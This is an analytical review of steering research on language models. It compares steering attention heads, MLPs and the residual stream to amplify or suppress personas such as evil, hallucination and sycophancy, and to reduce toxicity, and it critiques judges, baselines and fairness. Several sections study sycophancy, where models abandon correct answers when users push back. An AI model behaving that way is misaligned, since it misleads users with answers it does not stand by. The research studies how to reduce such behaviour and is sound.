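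Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads because the same three heads ranked highest for all six personas in Llama, and in Qwen one set of three ranked highest for all five personas steered at layer 20. This makes it less likely that the heads reflect an accident of one persona's prompts. But every persona prompt opens by naming the persona ("You are a Humorous assistant"), and every contrasting prompt opens with "You are a helpful assistant", so heads that respond to any departure from the default assistant would also score highly for all six.

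Steering the heads one at a time, at a strength of 7.5, raised the trait score in each case. Which of the three worked best depended on the persona. Heads with higher contribution scores tended to have larger effects.

Izawa and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by asking for a persona in the system prompt and setting the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, starting with Qwen's layer 20 and continuing with layers 15 and 19. The trait score fell sharply. It barely changed when they removed random heads, or high-scoring heads from two layers where steering had done little. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady. They included layers 15 and 19 because steering there had also amplified personas. Control of the persona is therefore less concentrated than the abstract's "only three heads" suggests.

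### What a collapse of coherence looks like

MMLU and perplexity can fail to show when steered text stops making sense, so the comparison of sites uses a judge's coherence score. Izawa and colleagues found the same problem with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. IFEval scores declined only modestly, and later than coherence did. Coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed one.

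The trait score can't detect the collapse in coherence either. In one published example, Qwen was asked for humorous recycling advice. Without steering, the answer scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. At a steering strength of 2, the answer was mostly the word "like" and scored 2.2 for coherence, but the judge still gave it 68.8 for humour.

Three people checked the judge by choosing between pairs of answers, and agreed with it 92.8% of the time on traits and 91.7% on coherence. In each pair, the judge had scored one answer above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so the agreement confirms that it can recognise large differences but is little evidence that it can recognise small ones. The coherence instructions also give full marks only to answers without hallucinations, which penalises amplifying the hallucination persona at every site.

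### Five places to steer

Four of the five sites add a vector at the same point, between the attention and the MLP of the chosen layer. Let D_x be the difference of means in the stream arriving at the layer, and D₃ the part of D that comes from the three selected heads. With x′ for the stream after attention, as before, three of the interventions are:

- Stream after attention: x′ + α(D_x + D)
- Whole attention output: x′ + αD
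- Selected heads: x′ + αD₃

The fourth intervention adds one or two opposing heads, which have negative scores, to the selected ones. Izawa and colleagues thought these heads might help keep the text coherent. The fifth is the standard residual method, which computes the vector after the layer's MLP and adds it there.

Apart from the choice of strengths, the first three interventions therefore vary only in which differences go into the vector. The experiment thus tests head selection much more directly than a comparison between ITI and a residual-stream method that uses other layers.

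Increasing the steering strength at each site gives a curve of trait score against coherence. The summary score is the best trait score available at or above each level of coherence, averaged over levels from 80 up to the highest that all sites reach. Suppose the upper limit is 95 and a site has a trait score of 30 at coherence 95, 50 at 88 and 70 at 82. The best available score is then 30 for the top 7 points of coherence, 50 for the next 6 and 70 for the last 2, so the summary score is (7 × 30 + 6 × 50 + 2 × 70) / 15, or about 43.

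The table shows the published scores averaged over the six personas. "Amplify" starts from the neutral prompt and adds the vector, while "suppress" starts from the persona prompt and subtracts it. Higher is better in every column, so the suppression scores are presumably 100 minus the trait score.

| Where the vector comes from | Qwen, amplify | Qwen, suppress | Llama, amplify | Llama, suppress |
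|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP | 39.4 | 75.3 | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| Stream after attention | 47.1 | 84.3 | 51.6 | 76.5 |
| Whole attention output | 46.7 | 81.7 | 39.2 | 74.6 |
| Selected heads | 57.1 | 91.6 | 52.4 | 94.0 |
| Selected and opposing heads | 43.2 | 81.7 | 32.2 | 64.5 |

When each persona is counted separately, steering the selected heads scored best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen, including one tie, and in 9 of 12 in Llama. All four exceptions involve amplifying a harmful persona. In Qwen, steering the whole attention output scored higher than steering the heads on "evil" (25.8 against 18.2). In Llama, steering the residual stream after attention scored higher than steering the heads on evil (41.4 against 29.4), hallucination (56.3 against 38.5) and sycophancy (by only 0.1).

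Steering heads has the clearest advantage when suppressing a trait. In Llama, subtracting the hallucination vector scored 91.2 when applied to the heads and 50.5 when applied to the residual stream after attention. The results for amplification are closer. The heads' advantage there in Llama depends on the humorous persona, for which they scored 66.5 and the stream scored 42.4. Without that persona, the stream after attention would lead by 53.4 to 49.5.

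The size of the advantage also depends on which residual-stream method is the baseline. For suppressing personas in Llama, steering heads outperforms the standard method by about 52 points, but computing and adding the residual-stream vector before the MLP closes two thirds of that gap.

General ability follows a similar pattern. For suppression, steering the heads best preserved performance on MMLU, perplexity and IFEval. When Izawa and colleagues amplified harmful personas, steering the heads still did best on perplexity, but steering at the two residual-stream sites sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. In their plot captions, they report the same for amplification in general.

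### How equal was the treatment of the five sites?

Izawa and colleagues used the same layer for every site, but they chose it by steering attention and MLP outputs, so it may not be the best layer for steering the residual stream. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried every fourth layer for residual vectors and recommended layer 20 for most personas in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues' layer matched that recommendation for five personas in Qwen, where steering heads still worked better on average. In Llama, they steered at layer 14 instead of 16, so some of the heads' lead there may come from the choice of layer.

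The strengths also differed slightly. The three whole-layer sites had 11 strengths from 0.5 to 10, and the heads had 13, up to 14. Izawa and colleagues extended the range for heads because the trait score rose more gradually there, so the same increase in α changes behaviour less. This smaller step size matters more than the two extra settings, and it gives the curves for the heads finer detail.

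This affects the summary score, which doesn't interpolate between tested strengths. Suppose a stream vector gives a trait score of 40 at coherence 92 with α = 1, and 75 at coherence 78 with α = 1.5. The summary uses 40 for every coherence level from 80 to 92, although an untested strength between the two might give 60 at coherence 84. Testing more closely spaced strengths could raise the stream's score but not lower it. Measuring the effect would take a few more runs at each site.

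Unlike the ablation, the steering comparison also lacks a set of random heads. Steering three random heads from the same layer would show whether these particular heads matter or whether any small set produces a gentler vector. The version with opposing heads partly answers this. Adding two such heads to Llama's three cut its score for suppressing "evil" from 99.9 to 13.2, so the composition of the set clearly matters.

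### Less concentration in two larger models

Izawa and colleagues repeated the search for heads in Gemma-3-12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. They found heads with strong effects on personas in both models, but these heads were spread over several layers.

In Gemma, steering the attention output raised trait scores at every second layer from 18 to 28, and no layer stood out in the cosine similarities. In layer 24, heads 7 and 8 had the highest contribution scores, but head 2 also had a strong effect. Coherence didn't fall even when the trait score peaked, so head selection may have less to fix in this model.

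In Qwen3, the effective layers were 27, 32 and 39, and the best one depended on the persona. Heads 10 and 22 had large effects that the contribution scores didn't fully predict. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the function over more layers. But the two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the cause. Izawa and colleagues didn't repeat the five-site comparison on either model.

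### Steering a model to keep its correct answer

Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to study a narrow kind of sycophancy. The model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that become wrong in the second. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

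Linear probes were trained to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm, with one probe per layer on the residual stream, one per layer on the MLP output and one per head. In Gemma, the best residual stream probe was 99.6% accurate, at layer 15, and the best MLP probe was 97.3% accurate, around layer 10. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had accurate probes.

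The wording of the replies may have made the dialogues easy to classify. In the published example, the reply that gives in begins with an apology, and the reply that holds firm begins with "I understand your doubt". A probe could tell the two apart from this wording alone, without detecting whether the model abandoned its answer.

Genadi and colleagues steered attention heads, the residual stream and the MLP using ITI's formula, with the probe's weights as the direction. This direction points towards sycophancy, so a negative α should reduce it. They compared steering the k heads with the most accurate probes to steering a single layer of the residual stream or the MLP.

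The table shows the percentage of first and second answers that are correct, where higher is better, and the sycophancy rate, where lower is better. The system prompt tells the model to be truthful and not to agree blindly with the user.

| Intervention | Gemma: first | Gemma: second | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: first | Llama: second | Llama: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
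| System prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Heads, random direction | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| MLP, random direction | 54.2 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| Heads, probe direction | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| MLP, probe direction | 50.0 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

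Steering heads gave the lowest sycophancy rate and the most correct second answers in both models. The system prompt came close in Llama, with 48.2% of second answers correct against 49.3% for steering heads, and also improved the first answers.

### What the percentages mean in answers

Nearly all of these figures fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA, so the counts can be recovered from them. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 correct answers without steering and 21 of 84 with it. This drop accounts for the whole gain in second-answer accuracy.

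Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct first answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With steering, 18 more of its second answers were correct, but ten of those came from wrong first answers that it corrected after the user's challenge. The vectors therefore seem to have improved Gemma's second answers more than they reduced its sycophancy.

The published answers from steered models support this reading. All five still begin by conceding the user's point, as in "You are correct to question me! My apologies." The content that follows changed, but not always for the better. One steered answer contains the popular misconception that most Greek and Roman statues were left whitish.

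Llama's improvement was also smaller in a second experiment, in which Genadi and colleagues compared linear probes with small neural networks. They used a different split of TruthfulQA and a different judge, but kept the number of heads and the steering strength from the main experiment. With linear probes, second-answer accuracy rose from 36.0% to 45.7% in Gemma but only from 36.0% to 39.6% in Llama, which had gained 12 points in the main experiment. (The researchers label these figures as sycophancy rates in their table but treat higher ones as better in their discussion.) Directions from the neural networks did worse than those from linear probes in both models.

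### Controls and transfer to MMLU and ARC

The controls in the table are random directions. In Llama, a random direction lowered the sycophancy rate by about as much as the probe's direction did in the MLP or the residual stream. The probe directions in those two places therefore show no clear effect of their own, while the probe directions in the heads do. But the experiment doesn't steer randomly chosen heads along their own probe directions, so it can't show whether ranking the heads by accuracy helped.

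Genadi and colleagues also tried the best head settings on parts of MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. Gemma's sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but barely changed on ARC (52.4% to 51.5%). Llama's fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. The system prompt did slightly better than steering for Llama on MMLU, at 58.3%. These results are modest evidence that the head vectors transfer. The test left out the MLP and the residual stream, so it doesn't show whether heads are a better place to steer than either.

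### How equal were heads, MLPs and the stream?

Steering used the same kind of direction and the same formula at all three sites, but the tuning differed. Genadi and colleagues report a grid search over the number of heads and the strength, but no equally full search for the other two sites. They also don't state that they chose the head settings on separate questions. In another table, steering one MLP layer in Llama at a strength of −10 gave 41.5% correct second answers, higher than the 39.8% in the main comparison.

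The selected heads also lie in several layers, while the main comparison steers the MLP or the residual stream in only one. Genadi and colleagues tried steering several MLP layers in Llama, and with four layers the accuracy of the first answers fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. However, they kept the strength at −10 throughout, so the total push grew with each added layer. A weaker push over the same layers might have worked better. They report no test of steering the residual stream in several layers.

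Using probe directions may have hurt steering in the residual stream most. In ITI's experiment, a probe direction steered much less effectively than a difference of means, which is the standard choice for residual steering. The comparison therefore shows that probe directions worked better in these heads than in the residual stream, but not that head steering beats residual steering as people normally do it.

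Genadi and colleagues attribute the advantage to what the heads attend to. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended more to the user's doubt and the model's own apology than the 32 with the least accurate probes. The researchers suggest that steering reduces this attention, but they didn't measure attention weights under steering. Adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change that head's attention weights, so any reduction would have to happen in later layers.

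They also compared the sycophancy directions with ITI's truthful directions in Gemma. The cosine similarity averaged −0.22, and about a third of the top 32 heads were the same. Steering towards truth improved both answers but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. They read the negative similarity as a sign of largely separate mechanisms, but one would also expect a small overlap here, since steering subtracts the sycophancy direction and so moves the heads slightly towards truth.

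### Does the residual stream mix in too much?

Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to off-target differences that a residual-stream vector picks up from everything earlier in the model. Their conference poster lists knowledge, time and space as examples. Genadi and colleagues suggest a looser version of this explanation, that the residual stream and the MLPs carry the signal more diffusely than a few heads do.

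The five-site comparison partly tests the first explanation. The vector for the whole attention output leaves out D_x, the differences accumulated in earlier layers. If those were the main problem, this vector should do clearly better than the one for the stream after attention. It did slightly worse in three of the four averages and much worse in the fourth, amplification in Llama. Results improved only when Izawa and colleagues also left out most of the heads in the same layer. If off-target differences are the cause, the important ones seem to come more from other heads in the same layer than from earlier layers.

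The effect of the opposing heads fits this account. Their contributions point partly against D, so adding them cancels some of the push along the persona's direction but can leave the components in other directions. Getting the same change in the trait then requires a larger α, which also enlarges those components.

None of this measures off-target content directly. Comparing each vector with known directions for topics or text length would do so, as Xenos and colleagues did with topic directions in the residual stream. Without such a measurement, we can't rule out that the selected heads write in a direction that later layers use more effectively, so less steering is needed.

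Selecting heads can't separate traits that are mixed within a single head. Shen, Sun and colleagues found that giving a model a distinctive style often makes its answers less truthful, which they attribute to style and truth directions being coupled within certain key heads. Steering such a head towards a style would affect truthfulness even if the vector contained nothing from the rest of the model.

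This explanation fits the sycophancy study less well, because a probe gives little weight to features that don't help separate the two sets. The probe direction would still include apology, which does help separate them, but this could happen in a head as easily as in the residual stream. Steering only one layer and using probe directions are at least as plausible explanations for the residual stream's poor result in that study.

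## LocUS: head-level and layer-level steering at matched strength

Selecting a few heads excludes what the others contribute, but the difference of means within a selected head can still include differences unrelated to the target property. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Locus* that selecting heads is not enough. Their method, LocUS (localized unembedding steering), also filters each selected head's vector to keep only directions tied to words associated with the property.

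Balancing the examples may not remove these differences either. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes steering vectors built from multiple-choice questions with balanced answer options. Biases towards particular options still predicted much of the variation in how well steering worked across questions.

### From a word list to a set of heads

LocUS takes its word list from the two sets of examples. If p₊(w) is word w's share of all words in the texts with the property, and p₋(w) its share in the other texts, the word scores

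p₊(w) log(p₊(w) / p₋(w))

LocUS also computes the score with the two sets swapped, drops common words such as "the", and keeps the top 70 words each way. Each token in these words has a row in the unembedding matrix W_U, and that row is a direction in the residual stream that raises the token's logit. These rows form the matrix U.

The next step scores each head by how well a few of these directions can reconstruct its output. This score comes from Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*. Let Y contain the head's contributions to the stream, W_O a, for many examples, after the model's final rescaling. A search then repeats three steps until it has chosen 50 directions:

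1. Choose the word direction with the largest total overlap, across all examples, with the part of Y not yet explained.
2. Find the combination of the directions chosen so far that comes closest to Y.
3. Subtract this combination from Y to get the new unexplained part.

All examples share the same 50 directions but have their own coefficients, which form a matrix C. The head's score is the share of Y's squared size that the reconstruction recovers:

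e = 1 − ‖Y − CU‖² / ‖Y‖²

LocUS keeps every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the model's average. This rule sets K automatically. In the main experiments, it selected 32 to 49 heads in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

For sentiment in DeepSeek-7B, head 3 in layer 24 scores 0.092, and the first words the search chooses for it are "really", "terrible", "quite", "great" and "wonderful". Head 21 in the same layer scores higher, at 0.111, but its words are "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series". The examples are film reviews, so head 21 seems to carry their topic more than their sentiment. The score measures how much of a head's output lies along the listed words, and a head can score well even if its output hardly differs between positive and negative reviews.

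Both scores are low in absolute terms, though 50 random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers would recover only about 1.2% of a typical vector. Like COMPASS's score, this score doesn't account for what later layers do with a head's output.

Basile and colleagues checked the ranking against random heads. Reversing the sign of the outputs of 32 heads in Mistral-7B cut toxic answers on two sets of prompts by 34% and 51%. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers raised toxicity by 13% on the first set and lowered it by 5% on the second. Tallini and colleagues don't repeat this control for steering vectors.

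### Removing part of each head's vector

To project a head's vector, LocUS first needs the word directions in terms of the head's own 128 numbers. It gets them from

Ũ = U D W_O

where D is a diagonal matrix that approximates the final rescaling by its average. Each row of Ũ gives the approximate direct effect of the head's 128 outputs on one token's logit. The same search selects 20 of these rows. With B for the matrix that has them as columns, and δ for the head's difference of means, the steering vector is

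v = Pδ, where P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

P keeps the part of δ that can be written as a combination of the 20 directions and removes the rest. Suppose a head has three outputs, δ is (2, 1, 3), and the selected directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The projection is then (2, 1, 0). If the third number tracked answer length, P would remove the unwanted push towards longer answers.

The projection can't remove an off-target difference that shows up in the vocabulary. If the toxic examples were mostly about politics, political words would enter the list and the projection could keep their directions. A user can delete such words by hand, which is easier than finding an unwanted direction in a list of numbers. Tallini and colleagues removed overly generic words in about a third of their toxicity settings and otherwise used the automatic lists.

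### Matching the total length

A few projected head vectors are much shorter in total than a set of residual-stream vectors, so the same α would steer far less. LocUS corrects for this by scaling the head vectors by

β = α × Σ‖sᵢ‖ / Σ‖W_O⁽ʲ⁾v⁽ʲ⁾‖

where sᵢ is the residual-stream difference of means in layer i and the lower sum runs over the steered heads. At equal α, the two interventions then have the same total length in the stream. For sentiment in Mistral-7B, an α of 3.5 gives a β of 63.7, so LocUS adds almost 64 times each selected head's projected difference.

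This match is rough, and Tallini and colleagues call it heuristic. It adds up the lengths of the head vectors before the layer combines them. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the same layer count as 4, but their sum has a length of only 2, so a single residual vector that counts as 4 pushes the stream twice as far. The formula also treats a given length as equally important in every layer, although the stream's length tends to grow with depth. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids this second problem by setting each push to a fixed fraction of the stream's length at the steered layer.

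Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α increases. The position of the peak depends on the token and the context, so two vectors of the same length can be at quite different points on their curves.

The main results don't hold the total length equal either. For each method, model and task, Tallini and colleagues chose the α that steered best on validation data while keeping MMLU above 99% of its unsteered value and at most doubling perplexity. The formula therefore mainly puts the α values they tried, from 0.25 to 4, on a similar scale. The fairness of the comparison depends more on the two limits, which are very unequal. A method that slightly lowers MMLU is restricted to a much smaller α than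 one that mainly raises perplexity.

### Four methods on three tasks

The toxicity test uses prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. In the sentiment test, the model continues the first eight tokens of a film review, and steering should make the continuation negative. The sycophancy test uses system prompts that ask for sycophancy, and a language model scores the answers from 0 to 100. The residual-stream baseline adds a difference of means at every layer. ITI steers the same number of heads as LocUS and chooses them by probe accuracy. The style modulation method of Izawa and colleagues steers heads in one layer.

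The table gives the percentage of toxic answers, the percentage of positive continuations and the sycophancy score. Lower is better throughout. The last column shows perplexity without steering, with the residual-stream method and with LocUS.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Residual stream | ITI | Style modulation heads | LocUS | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, toxicity | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 / 8.2 / 8.2 |
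| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 0.9 | 6.8 / 6.9 / 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B, sycophancy | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 7.2 / 7.4 / 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, toxicity | 24.1 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 10.7 / 12.0 / 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B, sentiment | 65.8 | 36.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 0.7 | 8.3 / 8.4 / 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B, sycophancy | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 14.9 | 10.7 / 11.4 / 20.4 |
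| Llama-8B, toxicity | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 9.4 / 11.2 / 14.3 |
| Llama-8B, sentiment | 67.5 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 51.8 | 11.9 | 8.5 / 8.6 / 13.6 |
| Llama-8B, sycophancy | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 9.4 / 9.5 / 11.4 |

These results are evidence against a general advantage for steering heads. In Llama, the residual-stream method cut the toxicity rate by 79% and steering style modulation heads cut it by 12%, while ITI raised it by 10%. The residual-stream method beat ITI on toxicity in all three models. Steering style modulation heads clearly beat the residual-stream method only on toxicity in DeepSeek.

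The two older head methods might have done better at different strengths, since Tallini and colleagues used only the strengths from the original papers. In several cases where style modulation heads had little effect, perplexity also barely changed. ITI scored well on sentiment in Llama, but MMLU fell from 64.9% to 61.4%. This drop is far outside the 1% limit, so the limit doesn't seem to have constrained ITI as it did the other methods.

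LocUS had the lowest score in seven of the nine rows, but it usually had the highest perplexity too. On sentiment in Mistral, LocUS raised perplexity from 6.8 to 11.6, while the residual-stream method raised it to 6.9. The two methods are easier to compare on toxicity in Mistral, where both ended at a perplexity of 8.2. There, LocUS left 2.0% of answers toxic, compared with 6.0% for the residual-stream method, and had a slightly higher MMLU score.

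LocUS still reduced toxicity more than residual-stream steering when Tallini and colleagues built everything from a separate collection of human-written comments. It cut the rate by 75 to 99% in the three models, compared with 60 to 89% for the residual stream. In DeepSeek-67B, LocUS did better on all three tasks, but the difference on sycophancy was small (54.4 to 58.2). There, the residual-stream method used the highest strength available and perplexity had risen only from 5.8 to 6.0, so a stronger vector might have closed the gap.

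None of these measurements shows whether the steered answers remained good. The perplexity figures measure how well the steered model predicts the openings of Wikipedia articles, and MMLU tests multiple-choice answers. Izawa and colleagues found that both kinds of measure can miss a collapse in coherence. The two published continuations from Llama are fluent, but a coherence score would be better evidence, especially since a toxicity classifier may give incoherent text a low toxicity score.

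### Llama's sycophancy

No method reduced Llama's sycophancy appreciably. The validation score stayed within a two-point range across all the strengths tried for LocUS, its variants and the residual-stream method. Tallini and colleagues call this a failure of difference-of-means steering in general, but other results contradict that.

Izawa and colleagues used difference-of-means vectors to suppress sycophancy in the same version of Llama, with prompts from the same collection. On their suppression score, where higher is better, steering the selected heads scored 91.5 and steering the residual stream after attention scored 65.2. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, also steered this model's residual stream, in conversations where the user pushes back. Changing the steering strength shifted the rate at which Llama endorsed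 the user's false claims by 22 percentage points, and the rate at which it endorsed the user's opinions by 59 points. The failure therefore more likely comes from how Tallini and colleagues built or applied their vectors than from Llama itself.

### What selection and projection each achieve

The ablations test each part of LocUS separately. Head selection alone adds the whole difference of means to the selected heads. Projection alone keeps only the word directions, either in the residual stream of every layer or in every head. The table averages the published results over the three models, and its last column gives the average increase in perplexity over all nine combinations of model and task.

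| Version | Toxicity | Sentiment | Sycophancy | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20.3 | 65.4 | 68.1 | – |
| Residual stream, no projection | 4.3 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 7% |
| Head selection alone | 1.8 | 3.2 | 57.7 | 43% |
| Projection alone, residual stream | 1.8 | 10.0 | 66.5 | 27% |
| Projection alone, all heads | 5.1 | 26.8 | 62.7 | 5% |
| Head selection and projection (LocUS) | 2.2 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 47% |

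Projection at all heads did about as well as the ordinary residual-stream method, so moving the intervention to heads gains little by itself. Head selection alone accounts for most of LocUS's gain, as Tallini and colleagues note. It beat unprojected residual-stream steering in all nine cases, although the margin for sycophancy in Llama was negligible.

Whether the gain requires selecting heads depends on the task. On toxicity, projecting the residual-stream vector worked as well on average as selecting heads. On sentiment in Mistral, the residual-stream version reduced positive continuations to 0.8% at a perplexity of 7.9, while LocUS reached 0.9% at 11.6. Tallini and colleagues describe the residual-stream version as steering too weakly. This is true of sycophancy and of sentiment in Llama, where selecting heads therefore adds most. On sentiment in Llama, the residual-stream version left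 26.4% of continuations positive, compared with 7.0% for head selection.

Adding projection to head selection has mixed effects. It lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy from 31.5 to 14.9, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 20.4, close to the limit. Tallini and colleagues say that LocUS did worse than head selection alone only on sentiment in Llama, but their table shows that it also did worse on sycophancy in Llama and, by small margins of 0.4 and 1.7 points, on toxicity in Mistral and Llama. Projection also improved MMLU by about 0.2 percentage points on average, which modestly supports the claim that it protects unrelated abilities.

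Projection may work better in the residual stream if the directions are chosen differently. Xenos and colleagues steered one layer, without selecting heads, using a single residual vector that they filtered by comparing several concepts. Their vectors outperformed an unfiltered difference of means in all 12 combinations of model and task they tried. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, their vectors averaged 0.84 on a test of open-ended concepts, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means. This score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the text expresses the concept, follows the prompt and stays fluent.

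In the LocUS ablations, selecting heads also changes both which layers are steered and what the steering vectors contain. Adding the ordinary residual-stream vector only in the layers that contain selected heads, with the same length in each layer, would separate the two effects. Tallini and colleagues did not run this test.
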